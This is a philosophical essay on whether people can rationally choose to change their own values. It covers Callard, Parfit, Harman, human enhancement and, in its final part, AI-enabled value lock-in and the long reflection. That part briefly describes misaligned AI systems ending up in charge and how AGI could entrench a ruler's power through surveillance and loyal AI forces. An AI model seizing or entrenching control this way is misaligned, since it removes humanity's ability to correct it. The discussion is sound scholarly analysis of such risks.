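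Whoever is right about Motörhead, people who are just starting out can't use the definition to tell whether they are aspiring. A recruit to a religious sect may have an inkling of something fine, teachers who plainly love it, and daily exercises at which he improves. If the sect's ideals are worthless, Callard can say that he was never aspiring, but he could not have known this from his own experience at the time. Thomason points out that even someone at a yoga class may not know whether she is beginning to feel relaxed or only telling herself so, especially when everyone around her thinks she ought to like yoga. Callard herself says that until an aspirant has finished, she cannot be sure that she even wants the value she is working towards.

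Jane can at least check as she goes along whether she hears more in a symphony than she did last month and whether she needs less chocolate. She can also talk to people who gave up on music as well as to those who love it. These checks are imperfect, since the recruit's doubts may fade with practice too. They are most useful while a person can still stop, as Callard did when she ended what she calls her "brief and doomed career as a classicist".

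### Whether any successful conversion would pass

If the later self sets the standard, any process that leaves a person satisfied with her new values might seem justified. A later self does not always approve of the change. In a joke Chang tells, an angel offers the head of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom, becomes wise, and says that she should have taken the money. But a person who took a pill that made her love drudgery would presumably be grateful for it.

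Callard can exclude the pill because she requires the change to be the person's own work, guided by some grasp of the value. Her requirement also excludes Pettigrew's example of someone who trains herself to like an oppressive society. That person works hard, but she never sees anything good in oppression. She wants contentment, which she already values, so she is cultivating herself, and her later approval has no special authority.

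The same requirement distinguishes two women for whom Pettigrew's formula gives the same result if they use the same weights. One is happily child-free and sees no value in parenthood, though she would rate it very highly if she became a parent. The other has the same present and future ratings, but she has begun to notice how close a friend is to her daughter and wants to understand it. On Callard's account, the second woman has a reason to go further that the first lacks, and this gives the account an advantage over a theory based only on ratings and weights.

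Callard also requires that there be a real value to learn about. Moral anti-realists cannot accept this, because they deny that any moral truths hold independently of what anyone values or would value. They therefore cannot say that the sect recruit failed to learn because there was no real value for him to learn about. They would have to object to how he changed, or say that he would reject the sect's ideals if he thought about them longer. A sect that changed its recruits patiently enough might avoid both objections.

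Real values can also compete. Callard observes that people who are very attached to their independence can become wonderful parents, and that couples who could not imagine a future without children can come to embrace the freedom of a childless life after infertility. Both groups have learned to appreciate something good. Either later self would approve of the choice that led to it, so someone who glimpses both goods at the outset can't use that approval to choose between them.

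### Changes whose direction nobody can name

Katsafanas notes that all of Callard's aspirants have models to follow, and that none of them aims at a value nobody else holds. Perhaps a pioneer could do without models. The first person to enjoy a new kind of music may have had an inkling of what was good about it, but she would have had no teacher to correct her, and aspirants rely heavily on people who already love the thing they are trying to love. The first patients to receive a cochlear implant could aspire to talk more easily with their hearing relatives, but not to whatever else hearing would come to mean to them.

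A person who cannot name any value she is reaching for has nothing to aspire to. The traveller in Europe is in this position, and so is anyone who would choose a radical enhancement of human capacities as an adventure. Chang's account doesn't cover these cases either. Someone can commit herself to an expedition into the unknown, but only as she now understands it, and what happens on the way may give her values she never committed herself to.

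McQueen's account goes further, since Julia can justify going to Syria without knowing who she will be when she returns. But she endorses helping her patients, and if the work left her indifferent to suffering, her reasons for going would not have been reasons to become indifferent.

To endorse a new value rationally, then, a person must already have at least a slight grasp of the good she is seeking, but she does not need to know how much it will be worth to her. Jane may have little more than a suspicion that people who love Bach hear something she doesn't. That is enough to justify another week of classes, though perhaps not an irreversible step.

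## The view that present values should decide

Callard holds that the later self sets the standard for whether a change succeeds or fails. The opposite view is that a person should judge a change in her values by the values she has now, no matter how pleased she expects to be with it afterwards.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young Russian who tries to make his present values bind his later self. He intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants, but he knows that his socialist ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, and to regard him as his "corrupted later self" if he ever asks her to. In middle age he does ask, and Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe that he cannot release her from her promise.

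A person who has received a promise can usually release the other person from it, even if he once said that he never would. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A friend who has promised to withhold cigarettes may ignore the smoker's begging because addiction impairs the smoker's judgement, but the middle-aged Russian has no such impairment. His wife can refuse him only if she thinks that she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married, who has in a sense ceased to exist. Parfit thinks this makes sense because he holds that a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, which can weaken.

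Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that dividing the husband into two selves does not favour the earlier one. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance. The wife may also have changed over the twenty years and no longer be the self who promised. The husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories or the rest of his character, so he keeps some right to release her. Beck adds that if losing his ideals amounts to dying, she is now his widow and not the wife whose consent the document requires.

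The young man's ideals also make the story more sympathetic. If a young landowner who despised the peasants made his wife promise never to let him give them anything, and he then became kinder with age, few people would want her to hold him to his earlier wishes. Parfit imagines a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, and who may no longer deserve punishment. A later self can be the better one, so values don't gain authority just by coming first. A defender of present values needs a reason to distrust the later self's opinion.

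### Changes that produce their own approval

Some changes would make a person approve of them whether or not they were good for her, so her approval afterwards is no evidence that they were. Suppose a woman thinks a change is as likely to be good as bad, and then meets someone who has been through it and approves. If 95 per cent of people would approve of the change whether it was good or bad, the probability that it is good stays at 50 per cent. If 95 per cent would approve of a good change but only 50 per cent of a bad one, the probability rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50), or about 66 per cent.

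In an extreme example from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens take over sleeping humans, who keep their memories but can no longer love or feel ambition. The changed humans think life is enormously better this way and set about converting everyone else (*Truly Human Enhancement*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Nicholas Agar). In *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, Agar (2018) argues that we should not welcome this change even if we are convinced we would have very positive experiences afterwards. He thinks it appropriate to give our attitudes before such a change priority over the ones we expect to have after it.

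A critic can apply the same argument to a person's present values. Her upbringing would probably have made her approve of whatever values it gave her, so her approval of her present values is not good evidence for them either. The best reply is that she relies on her present values because they are what she cares about and she has to choose on some basis, not because they are evidence of anything. This reply seems right, but it means the argument cannot show that her present values are better than her later ones.

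### Why later gladness can be reasonable and still prove little

The film makes the case look easy because something seems wrong with the aliens' approval. Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that later approval can mislead even when nothing is wrong with it.

People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad that they did it. Harman was choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. A fourteen-year-old girl could reason in the same way that she should have a baby now because she will love it and be glad that she had it. Harman takes it as uncontroversial that this girl should wait. But the gladness the girl predicts would be reasonable. A mother who loves her son can reasonably be glad that he exists, even if she knows that her life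 would have gone better if she had waited and had a different child.

Harman traces the girl's mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under it, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and be in at least as good a position to judge. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, so a person can defer to her well-informed later self as she would to an expert. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, and that changes. The mother's love for her son gives her a reason to be glad she had him, and the girl does not have that reason yet.

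Being glad whichever option she took would also not make the girl's choice reasonable, and it would be a mistake to choose the option she would be more strongly glad about. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, and she knows she should not have one. Yet if she had the child, she could not bear to think of it not existing, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only mildly satisfied at having been prudent. Pettigrew's weighted average may face a similar problem, since a parent's high rating of parenthood may largely express love for a particular child.

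Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad is usually a good reason to believe that one should do something. It was a good reason for her to work on the paper, because the facts that would make her glad also made working the better choice. It stops being a good reason when a person can see that her gladness would come from a new attachment, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

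Harman applies this to a decision about joining the army reserves in peacetime. She is now fairly content to be lazy and to challenge authority, but she expects the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would come to value these traits. She argues that this expectation does not show she should join.

Harman's argument weakens the authority of the later self, but it doesn't prove that present values should decide. Harman judges the girl's choice by what would be better in all the ways she ought to care about. If the girl already longs for a baby, her present values may favour having one, and Harman would still tell her to wait. Only someone who doubts that there is any standard beyond what people value is under pressure to rely on present values, or on some average of several selves' values.

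### What people say about living with a disability

Carel, Kidd and Pettigrew found that people with serious illnesses and disabilities rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people expect. This is a hard case for anyone who distrusts later approval. One explanation is that these people have gained insight. A man who uses a wheelchair may have discovered that he can still do most of what he cared about, or that friendship matters more than he had realised. Another explanation is that he has lowered his standards and now considers good a life he would once have thought poor. Philosophers call a preference formed in this second way adaptive, and compare it to that of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

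Healthy people may also have a distorted picture of disability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that our culture much more readily casts disabled people as brave inspirations than as people thriving in unconventional bodies. If so, healthy people's expectations are hardly a neutral standard for judging the ratings.

Harman offers another explanation in her discussion of deafness. Many adults who grew up deaf are glad that nobody cured them as babies. Barnes criticises the view that such a preference is merely adaptive, and Harman agrees that the preference is not misguided. Deafness has shaped these people's characters and friendships, and they cannot identify with the hearing people they might have been. But Harman thinks their gladness does not show that a deaf life is as good as a hearing one. She argues that being deaf is worse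 because it limits a person's possibilities without bringing benefits that outweigh the loss. She accepts that this claim is controversial, and the gladness of deaf adults is no more evidence for it than against it.

A listener can learn something about which explanation is right by asking for reasons. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, says we should be cautious if someone's main reason for rating her life highly is that she would otherwise not be herself, or would not have her child. If she has compared what she gained with what she lost, we can generally rely on what she says. This test is better at detecting attachment than lowered standards, since a person can make a careful comparison using her new standards. It may help to ask about details that depend less on standards, such as how much pain she is in and how often she sees her friends.

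Someone who wants to choose by her present values needs to know why people who have been through a change rate their lives differently from how others expect to. Suppose a woman who may lose a leg expects that she would rate her life afterwards at 30, while amputees rate theirs at 70 on the same scale. Suppose also that 25 points of the difference come from her mistakes about the facts, such as how soon people return to work, and the other 15 from amputees caring less about sport. If she had the facts right, her present values would put that life at 30 + 25 = 55, and she should use this number rather than her uninformed guess or the amputees' own rating. But a survey of wellbeing gives only the 30 and the 70. To divide up the difference, she would have to find out why the amputees answered as they did, and the two parts may be hard to separate, because some amputees may care less about sport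 as a result of something they have learned.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar uses present values to argue against some ways of changing the human species. In his 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement*, he distinguishes moderate enhancement, which raises human abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible, from radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that. A drug that made someone as fast as today's best athletes would be a moderate enhancement. Running a marathon in fifteen minutes or living for a thousand years would require a radical one. Agar accepts some moderate enhancements but rejects all radical ones.

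Agar doesn't deny that radical enhancement would be useful, since people with vastly greater intelligence could cure cancer. He objects that it would destroy much of what we value for its own sake. If every chess player had a chip that could evaluate 200 million positions a second, as the computer Deep Blue could, nobody would develop a talent for chess over many years, as Garry Kasparov did. In the *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he gives the example of Jane Austen's novels, which we care about because of what we learn from them about human beings.

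Radically enhanced people might not miss what they had lost. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) reports that Agar thinks they would find their earlier experiences and achievements boring, and would lose touch with the people they used to be. They might well acquire new values that suited them better. Agar answers that we should decide by the values we have now, not those of hypothetical beings we might become. He calls this standard the anthropocentric ideal, and contrasts it with an objective ideal that measures an enhancement by how much it increases a capacity.

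Agar's predictions are open to doubt. He thinks, for example, that people with very long lives ahead of them would give up foreign travel and fast cars as too dangerous. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that many young people risk their lives now, though they have decades to lose. The review also compares Agar to the Romans who feared the early Christians and to the white southerners who defended segregation in the United States. Like Agar, both groups saw the changes they resisted as a threat to their deepest values. If everyone should choose by present values, then so should the segregationists, and Agar needs a further reason to say that they were wrong to resist. The comparison doesn't show that Agar's own values are mistaken.

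Brennan argues that people could reach radical enhancement without any of the losses Agar fears, through a series of moderate enhancements. If people now live for 80 years and each generation lengthens its children's lives by a quarter, the first generation of children would live for 100 years and the twelfth for more than 1,100. To protect each person's identity, Brennan requires every new enhancement to be moderate compared with what that person could already do. Some enhancements would therefore have to come before birth or in early childhood.

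On this path nobody undergoes a radical change, but the first generation's values could still disappear by the end. The law graduate who drifted into a corporate career also took only small steps. Whether the first generation should object depends on what its members value. If they care only about their own attachments and memories, they lose nothing. If they also want their distant descendants to care about Austen, they have a reason to refuse the first step, or at least to worry about later ones.

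### Futures too strange to judge

Agar thinks we can judge a radically enhanced life by human standards and find it worse. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel claims instead that human standards eventually stop applying. We know what is wrong with murdering a human being, but Hoel sees no way to apply that idea to a digital mind that can copy itself without limit, or to a single mind spread over a planet. He concludes that people who care about the long-term future should try to keep humanity human as well as prevent its extinction.

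Since it is hard to say what counts as human, Hoel proposes a "Shakespeare Test" of whether a future civilisation would still reflect aspects of Shakespeare's work and whether its members could still appreciate the plays. He describes three futures that he thinks would fail. In one, genetically designed people look down on everyone else. In another, intelligent machines without consciousness have replaced us. In the third, all human minds have merged into one.

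Hoel calls these futures horrors, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that we cannot judge them. If we could not judge an inhuman future, we would have no more reason to prevent it than to bring it about. His conclusion rests on a separate claim, that being human has moral worth in itself, beyond happiness or pleasure. He cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose characters are happy on drugs but have no real human relationships. His reaction to the novel, which many readers will share, is a judgement by present human values, much like Agar's.

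The Shakespeare Test may also be too strict. People who had entirely overcome jealousy might find *Othello* baffling. Something would be lost, but most people who have suffered from jealousy would not call the result a horror. Some parts of human life seem well worth losing by our present values.

### Openness to change as a present value

Russell Blackford (2021) starts from much the same place as Agar but reaches a more permissive conclusion. In *Destiny and Desire*, he denies that any values have authority over us regardless of what we care about. He finds it plausible that we can only act on our current desires and values. But these would rule out changing our values only if they included a wish to keep our values the same, and he doubts that most people have such a wish. Children generally want to grow up, even though they may sense that they will then care about different things.

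People are also dissatisfied with human nature by human standards. Blackford cites LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer, who say they simply dislike our tendency to violent aggression and would like to moderate it. Ageing is another example. We function near our peak from our late teens to our late thirties and then decline, and someone who resents this can want a longer youth without having a posthuman's values. Blackford also doubts that humans share enough values to support Agar's ideal. Nearly everyone cares about their family and the security of their society, but beyond these basics people disagree a good deal.

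Blackford nevertheless thinks this openness does not justify rushing into radical enhancement, which he calls "doubly unknown" because it would transform people and nobody has yet been through it. A would-be doctor can get some idea of how her values may change from other doctors, but the first radically enhanced people would have nobody to ask, and would be on an adventure rather than aspiring to anything. Whole societies often change without anyone to learn from, but Blackford worries that radical enhancement could change far more, and relatively quickly. Because the risks are so hard to specify, he can offer little beyond the general advice to make the worst outcome as bearable as possible by our current values.

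He therefore recommends going through moderate enhancements first, with a review and a new decision after each one. He also says that no enhancement should weaken the empathy that holds societies together. Unlike Agar, he would be happy for humanity to shed many of its limits over relatively few generations.

### What the view forbids

A person who chooses by her present values can still choose to change them, provided those values give her sufficient reason to take the risk. Someone with a meta-preference for growth, for example, has a reason to accept some changes that she cannot foresee. The woman who rates her childless life at 60 and parenthood at 30 would have to value the chance to grow at more than 30 points for her present values to favour having a child.

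When a person cannot rate the new life at all, the value she places on openness to change can still justify a step toward it, as long as that value exceeds the most she could lose by her present standards. This is a good reason to prefer small, reversible steps.

A person can also be open to some kinds of change and not others. Someone who is glad to let friends and good arguments change her mind has no reason to welcome being taken over by the body snatchers. She cannot simply reject every change that would lead her to approve of it afterward, because coming to love a child reliably does that too. But she can distinguish the two cases by her present values, since she already thinks well of love and would hate to lose the ability to feel it.

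Blackford's reviews are harder to defend than his small steps. The reviewers will judge each step by values that the step may have changed, and body snatchers, for example, would approve of their own progress. A review could still find things that are harmful by both the old and the new values, such as illness, but it could easily miss the loss of something that people no longer cared about. One remedy would be to write down before each step what would count as failure, and to require the reviewers to use that list. But this resembles the Russian's document, and the reviewers could object, as Beck does on behalf of the middle-aged husband, that an earlier self has no right to bind them.

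Blackford himself gives a reason not to bind later generations too tightly. He remarks that if our ancestors had been better able to predict the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. Most readers will be glad that they didn't, but this gladness is a product of those same changes, so it is weak evidence that our ancestors would have been wrong to prevent them. Since Blackford denies that any values are objectively authoritative, he cannot say that our ancestors would have blocked progress towards the moral truth. He can say only that we prefer our values to theirs, and that many of us now value openness.

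Someone who believes in moral truths can go further and argue that our ancestors might have prevented real improvements by following their own values, and that we could make the same mistake about our descendants.

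## The argument for keeping values open before powerful AI fixes them

Earlier generations could not bind their descendants to their values for long, even when they tried. They died, their children disagreed with them, and the institutions they founded came to serve other purposes. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove these obstacles, letting whoever held power at the right moment fix their values for an extremely long time. They argue that humanity should therefore keep its values open to reflection until it knows better which ones it wants to preserve.

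### How AI could make lock-in possible

Values or institutions are locked in when they stay the same for a very long time and hardly anyone can change them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a human can, would make lock-in technically feasible. They say much less about how likely anyone is to attempt it. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, restates and extends their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

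The argument begins with the claim that AGI could keep a set of values from changing. Judges have to apply a written constitution to cases its authors never imagined, so over the centuries they may read it quite differently even though its wording stays the same. A government with AGI could instead train a system to understand a set of values in detail, store it, and consult it about each new case. Computers can detect and repair damaged data, so the stored copy could stay exact for millions of years, and copies kept elsewhere would survive a local disaster. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

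Someone or something also has to act on the stored values. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials with desires of their own. AI systems could take over all of this work if people learned how to give them the intended goals. Nobody has fully solved this problem, known as the alignment problem, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that people could with enough time and effort. If AI development continues without a solution, they think misaligned AI systems could end up in charge. So failing to solve alignment would probably not leave humanity with the changeable institutions it has now.

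Even a well-aligned system might change its goals as it learned. The institution could guard against this by restarting an unaltered copy of the original system for important decisions, or by having several copies vote. Suppose each of three copies has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted on some question, independently of the others. The chance that at least two have drifted is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

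or just under 3 per cent. Voting would not help if the same new argument led every copy away from the original values. An institution that feared this could keep its systems away from such arguments, and in the extreme case it could put a stop to philosophy altogether.

Finally, the institution must be strong enough that no rival can overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine one that starts with uncontested military and economic power. It could spread copies of everything it needs across the Earth and later to other planets. Natural disasters would threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for a few years, and an AI-run economy could survive that by using other sources of energy. The institution would also need enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a competing power or settling space on their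 own. It might then last for millions of years and perhaps trillions, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources.

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He also thinks a single power could take over the world only if one AI system's abilities leapt ahead very suddenly, which he doubts will happen. His examples show that a long life is not enough to keep values stable. They count less against the proposal to restart and consult the original system, because a firm cannot bring back its founder to consult. His doubt that a single power could take over seems harder to answer.

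MacAskill's later essay describes some ways lock-in could happen without a world ruler. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to enforce it. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that settle them first could keep them indefinitely. People may also become able to edit their own beliefs, and a religious zealot might then choose to make his faith unshakeable. Parents and companies could design new people and AI systems to share the moral views of the day. If moral progress depends on new generations seeing things differently, it might then stop without anyone intending it.

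A dictator with the same powers would hardly need to spy on his subjects, because he could design them to approve of him. Their approval would be no better evidence than the body snatchers' approval.

MacAskill also argues that leaders would not need all of this technology at the outset. Suppose a world government can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods would add up to 10,230 years. But if the government had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving all ten would be only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). Lock-in therefore requires the risk of losing power to shrink from one period to the next. MacAskill expects it to shrink, because advanced AI would help leaders to foresee threats and avoid mistakes, and because there would eventually be few new inventions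 left to disrupt their rule.

There may not be much time to prepare. In 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, could arrive within two to three years.

### Commitments that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes ways to keep humanity's options open, though he warns that some of them may prove misguided. One is that every major new law or institution should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew it. The period could instead depend on how much computing has taken place, since an AI-run society might change more in one year than ours does in twenty. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years.

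Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, started with interim agreements. Its members began to negotiate definitive ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join. MacAskill thinks temporary rules would be especially useful where nobody yet knows what a good decision would be, as with the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space.

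MacAskill would also like governments to delay large-scale space settlement, prevent autocracies from dominating the world after AGI, and slow AI development when it becomes very rapid. Slowing down is difficult because each country may hope to overtake the others while they hold back. He is somewhat hopeful, since few leaders would want to govern an economy that doubled every six months.

An expiry date protects people only if they can still refuse to renew. A ruler with a loyal AI army could renew his own powers every 20 years, and citizens he had designed to approve of him would vote for the renewal. So a society that relied on expiry dates would also need lasting rules about who controls the army and how far anyone may shape the voters. MacAskill had already described this difficulty in his 2022 book as the "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent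 a more thorough lock-in of values.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for keeping values open is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, thinks about its values before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three phases. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction and keep it low, then reflect, and only then pursue its potential. Ord suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years.

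MacAskill now treats it as one version of a broader idea, which he calls "viatopia" in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a stage from which society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares this to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but can still see the sense in climbing to higher ground.

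The argument for waiting relies on option value, the extra value of a choice that leaves later choices open when people may learn more in the meantime. Suppose that a government can fix today's values now. The outcome scores 100 if reflection would have endorsed those values and 20 if it would not, leaving aside for the moment whose values set the scores. At even odds, fixing them now has an expected value of

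0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60.

If the government waits, it loses 10 points from the delay, learns which values people would endorse on reflection, and then fixes those. Waiting is therefore worth 100 − 10 = 90 points, 30 more than fixing values now.

This assumes that the reflection goes well. Suppose instead that there is a probability *q* that something corrupts it, so that people end up endorsing values that score only 20. Waiting is then worth

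100(1 − *q*) + 20*q* − 10 = 90 − 80*q*,

which is more than 60 as long as *q* is below 0.375. A government should therefore wait even if it thinks there is a one in three chance that reflection will go wrong.

The answer also depends on how confident people are in their present values. If *p* is the probability that reflection would endorse today's values, fixing them now is worth 20 + 80*p*, and waiting is better when *p* + *q* is less than 0.875. For someone who is 70 per cent sure of today's values, waiting is better only if *q* is below 0.175, while for someone who is 90 per cent sure, fixing them now is better even if nothing could corrupt the reflection.

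In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai gives reasons to think that *q* could be high. He argues that humanity has bigger problems than a lack of time to think, because people are bad at philosophy without realising it, care a great deal about status while rarely admitting it, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. But these flaws also make it less likely that today's values are the right ones to make permanent. If *p* is only 0.2, waiting is better as long as *q* is below 0.675. Dai concludes that humanity should spend a long time correcting its flaws before it builds very powerful AI, though he accepts that the attempt may fail.

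Ord replied to Dai that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He is optimistic because people have made a lot of moral progress over the past three thousand years, often in very difficult circumstances and when few were free to think about moral questions. Another commenter suggested that much of this progress came from technology, which made decent behaviour easier; a rich person in 2026, for example, has no need of slaves. If so, people who held back technology to reflect might also hold back one of the causes of moral progress. It is hard to tell from history which explanation is right, because moral and technological progress have largely happened together.

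### Hanson's objection and the cost of waiting

Hanson (2021) attacks the whole proposal in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people's small choices in the same direction add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to undo. To prevent such changes for centuries, humanity would need a world government much more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People living under it would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the discussion required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever.

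Ord says this is a straw man. He wants to delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy, not to ban all new ones until the reflection is over. People would go on arguing, voting, inventing and changing their minds in the usual messy way. He is wary of giving the reflection a formal structure because he thinks that could make it more likely to get stuck.

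This answers the charge that society would have to stand still, but part of Hanson's objection remains. Somebody would have to stop every country and company from building superintelligence for centuries, which would probably get harder as computers became cheaper. In his response to MacAskill's book, Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to limit competition and protect reflection might itself cause lock-in. Felix Stocker, whom he quotes, expects such a period to require authoritarian institutions, and asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

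The option-value calculation can include this risk. Let *r* be the probability that the waiting never ends, and suppose this outcome is worth nothing. The expected value of waiting falls to 90 − 80*q* − 90*r*. If *q* is 0.2, waiting is better than fixing today's values as long as *r* is below about 0.16. On these numbers, anyone who thinks Hanson's prediction is more likely than that should reject the long reflection, although they might still accept a shorter delay.

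A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested forbidding only changes that people could not reverse even in principle. Hanson replied that reversibility depends on how much cost and coordination one allows, and that with enough of both, perhaps nothing short of extinction is irreversible. He also said he would prefer a future run by competing emulations of human brains, as described in his book *The Age of Em*, to an eternal long reflection. Some of his critics consider that future a disaster, so they disagree with him about what would be worth saving as well as about politics.

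The cost of waiting also depends on what one cares about. Ord thinks humanity could ideally take thousands of years, and calculates that it could wait at most millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it might achieve in the universe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had similarly argued that it is worth spending thousands of years to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by a couple of per cent. On that view, a cost of 10 is far too high. If waiting cost only 0.1, it would be worthwhile for any *q* up to about 0.499.

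For people alive today, 10 may be far too low an estimate of the loss from waiting. If superintelligence would cure diseases that are killing them, they would lose almost everything by waiting for centuries. If the loss were 40, waiting would be no better than fixing today's values, even if reflection could never go wrong. Ord includes genetic improvement of human biology among the steps that might call for reflection first. One participant in the forum discussion imagined that scientists could stop ageing within a century, and thought it unrealistic to expect people to go without the treatment for a thousand years while others debated it.

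Making humanity safer can also conflict with keeping its options open. Settling other planets might protect humanity from a disaster on Earth, but it could also permanently decide who owns most of the universe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* notes that, because of such trade-offs, it may be wrong to picture the future as two separate stages, first safety and then reflection.

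### If there are no moral truths to discover

For someone who believes in moral truths, the point of reflection is to find them, and fixing today's values is dangerous because they may be false. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that if moral truths exist, every institution that kept thinking seriously about ethics might eventually arrive at similar values. The main danger would then come from institutions that refused to do this.

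Moral anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths, so they need another account of what reflection could get right. Lukas Gloor, in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), suggests that a person can be right or wrong about her idealised values, the ones she would hold if she were perfectly wise and informed. He imagines her in a comfortable house by a lake with a superintelligent adviser. She can talk to simulated philosophers, experience life as someone of another sex or class, and test whether reading the same books in another order would have led her to different views.

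The last experiment might well show that she would. Gloor thinks that many people's idealised values are at least partly undefined, because equally reasonable ways of reflecting would lead them to different conclusions. If so, "the values that reflection would endorse" in the option-value example would not refer to any one set of values, and waiting longer would not reveal one.

Anti-realists can still have a reason to wait if they have a meta-preference for growth, meaning that they don't want their present values to be their last. Many people have this preference. They have changed their minds because of good arguments or because they got to know people unlike themselves, and they are glad they did and hope to do so again. Gloor says that he doesn't feel he has moved randomly from one moral view to another, and that he expects to change his mind in similar ways in future. Lock-in would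 frustrate the hope for further growth even if there were no moral truth to find.

This is a real reason, but only for people who have the wish. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she would keep her values after reflecting, and that nothing would corrupt her reflection. With the earlier numbers, she would score fixing them now at 92 and waiting at 90, so she should wait only if she valued growth itself at more than 2 points. The zealot who wants unshakeable faith gives growth no value or a negative one. *Reminder*, an essay about how AI should treat people's values, observes that people who work on alignment tend to assume the AI will serve somebody like themselves, who is willing to question her own moral beliefs, though many people are not.

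Gloor doesn't think people who resist reflection are making a mistake. If someone already has a moral view she wants to build her life around, she would lose something by giving it up for whatever a long and strange process of reflection produced. He thinks nobody should be completely closed or completely open, and that there is no single right place in between. A person who is open at first must eventually commit to certain principles, or her reflection may never reach a conclusion. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who says that a person can't forever try to match the self she would become and must "actively create" herself.

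### Endorsing a process without seeing its result

A society that agreed to a long reflection would be accepting its conclusions before anyone knew what they were. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early proposal of this kind in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. The builders of a superintelligent AI would tell it to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and to act on those wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky recommended this method over giving the AI a list of human values, even though he could not say what the wishes would turn out to be.

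People often accept a procedure before they know its result. A defendant may agree that a jury trial is fair without knowing the verdict. But there is a fact about whether he committed the crime, so lawyers can study past trials and learn which rules tend to convict the innocent. An anti-realist has no such fact to check the results of moral reflection against, so she must judge the process in some other way.

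She could judge the process by her present attitudes, which may, for example, favor open debate over flattery and drugs. Carlsmith points out that her attitudes about how to reflect then determine what happens to all her other values, though it isn't obvious why they should have this privilege. If a process she trusts would lead her to stop caring about her children, she might reasonably conclude that she was wrong to trust it. Or she could ask whether she would approve of the process after going through it. But this test is too easy to pass, since successful brainwashing would also leave her approving of it.

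Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being urges him to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons no human could follow, and tells him that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He would become this being if he went through a process that gave him full information, but he still can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

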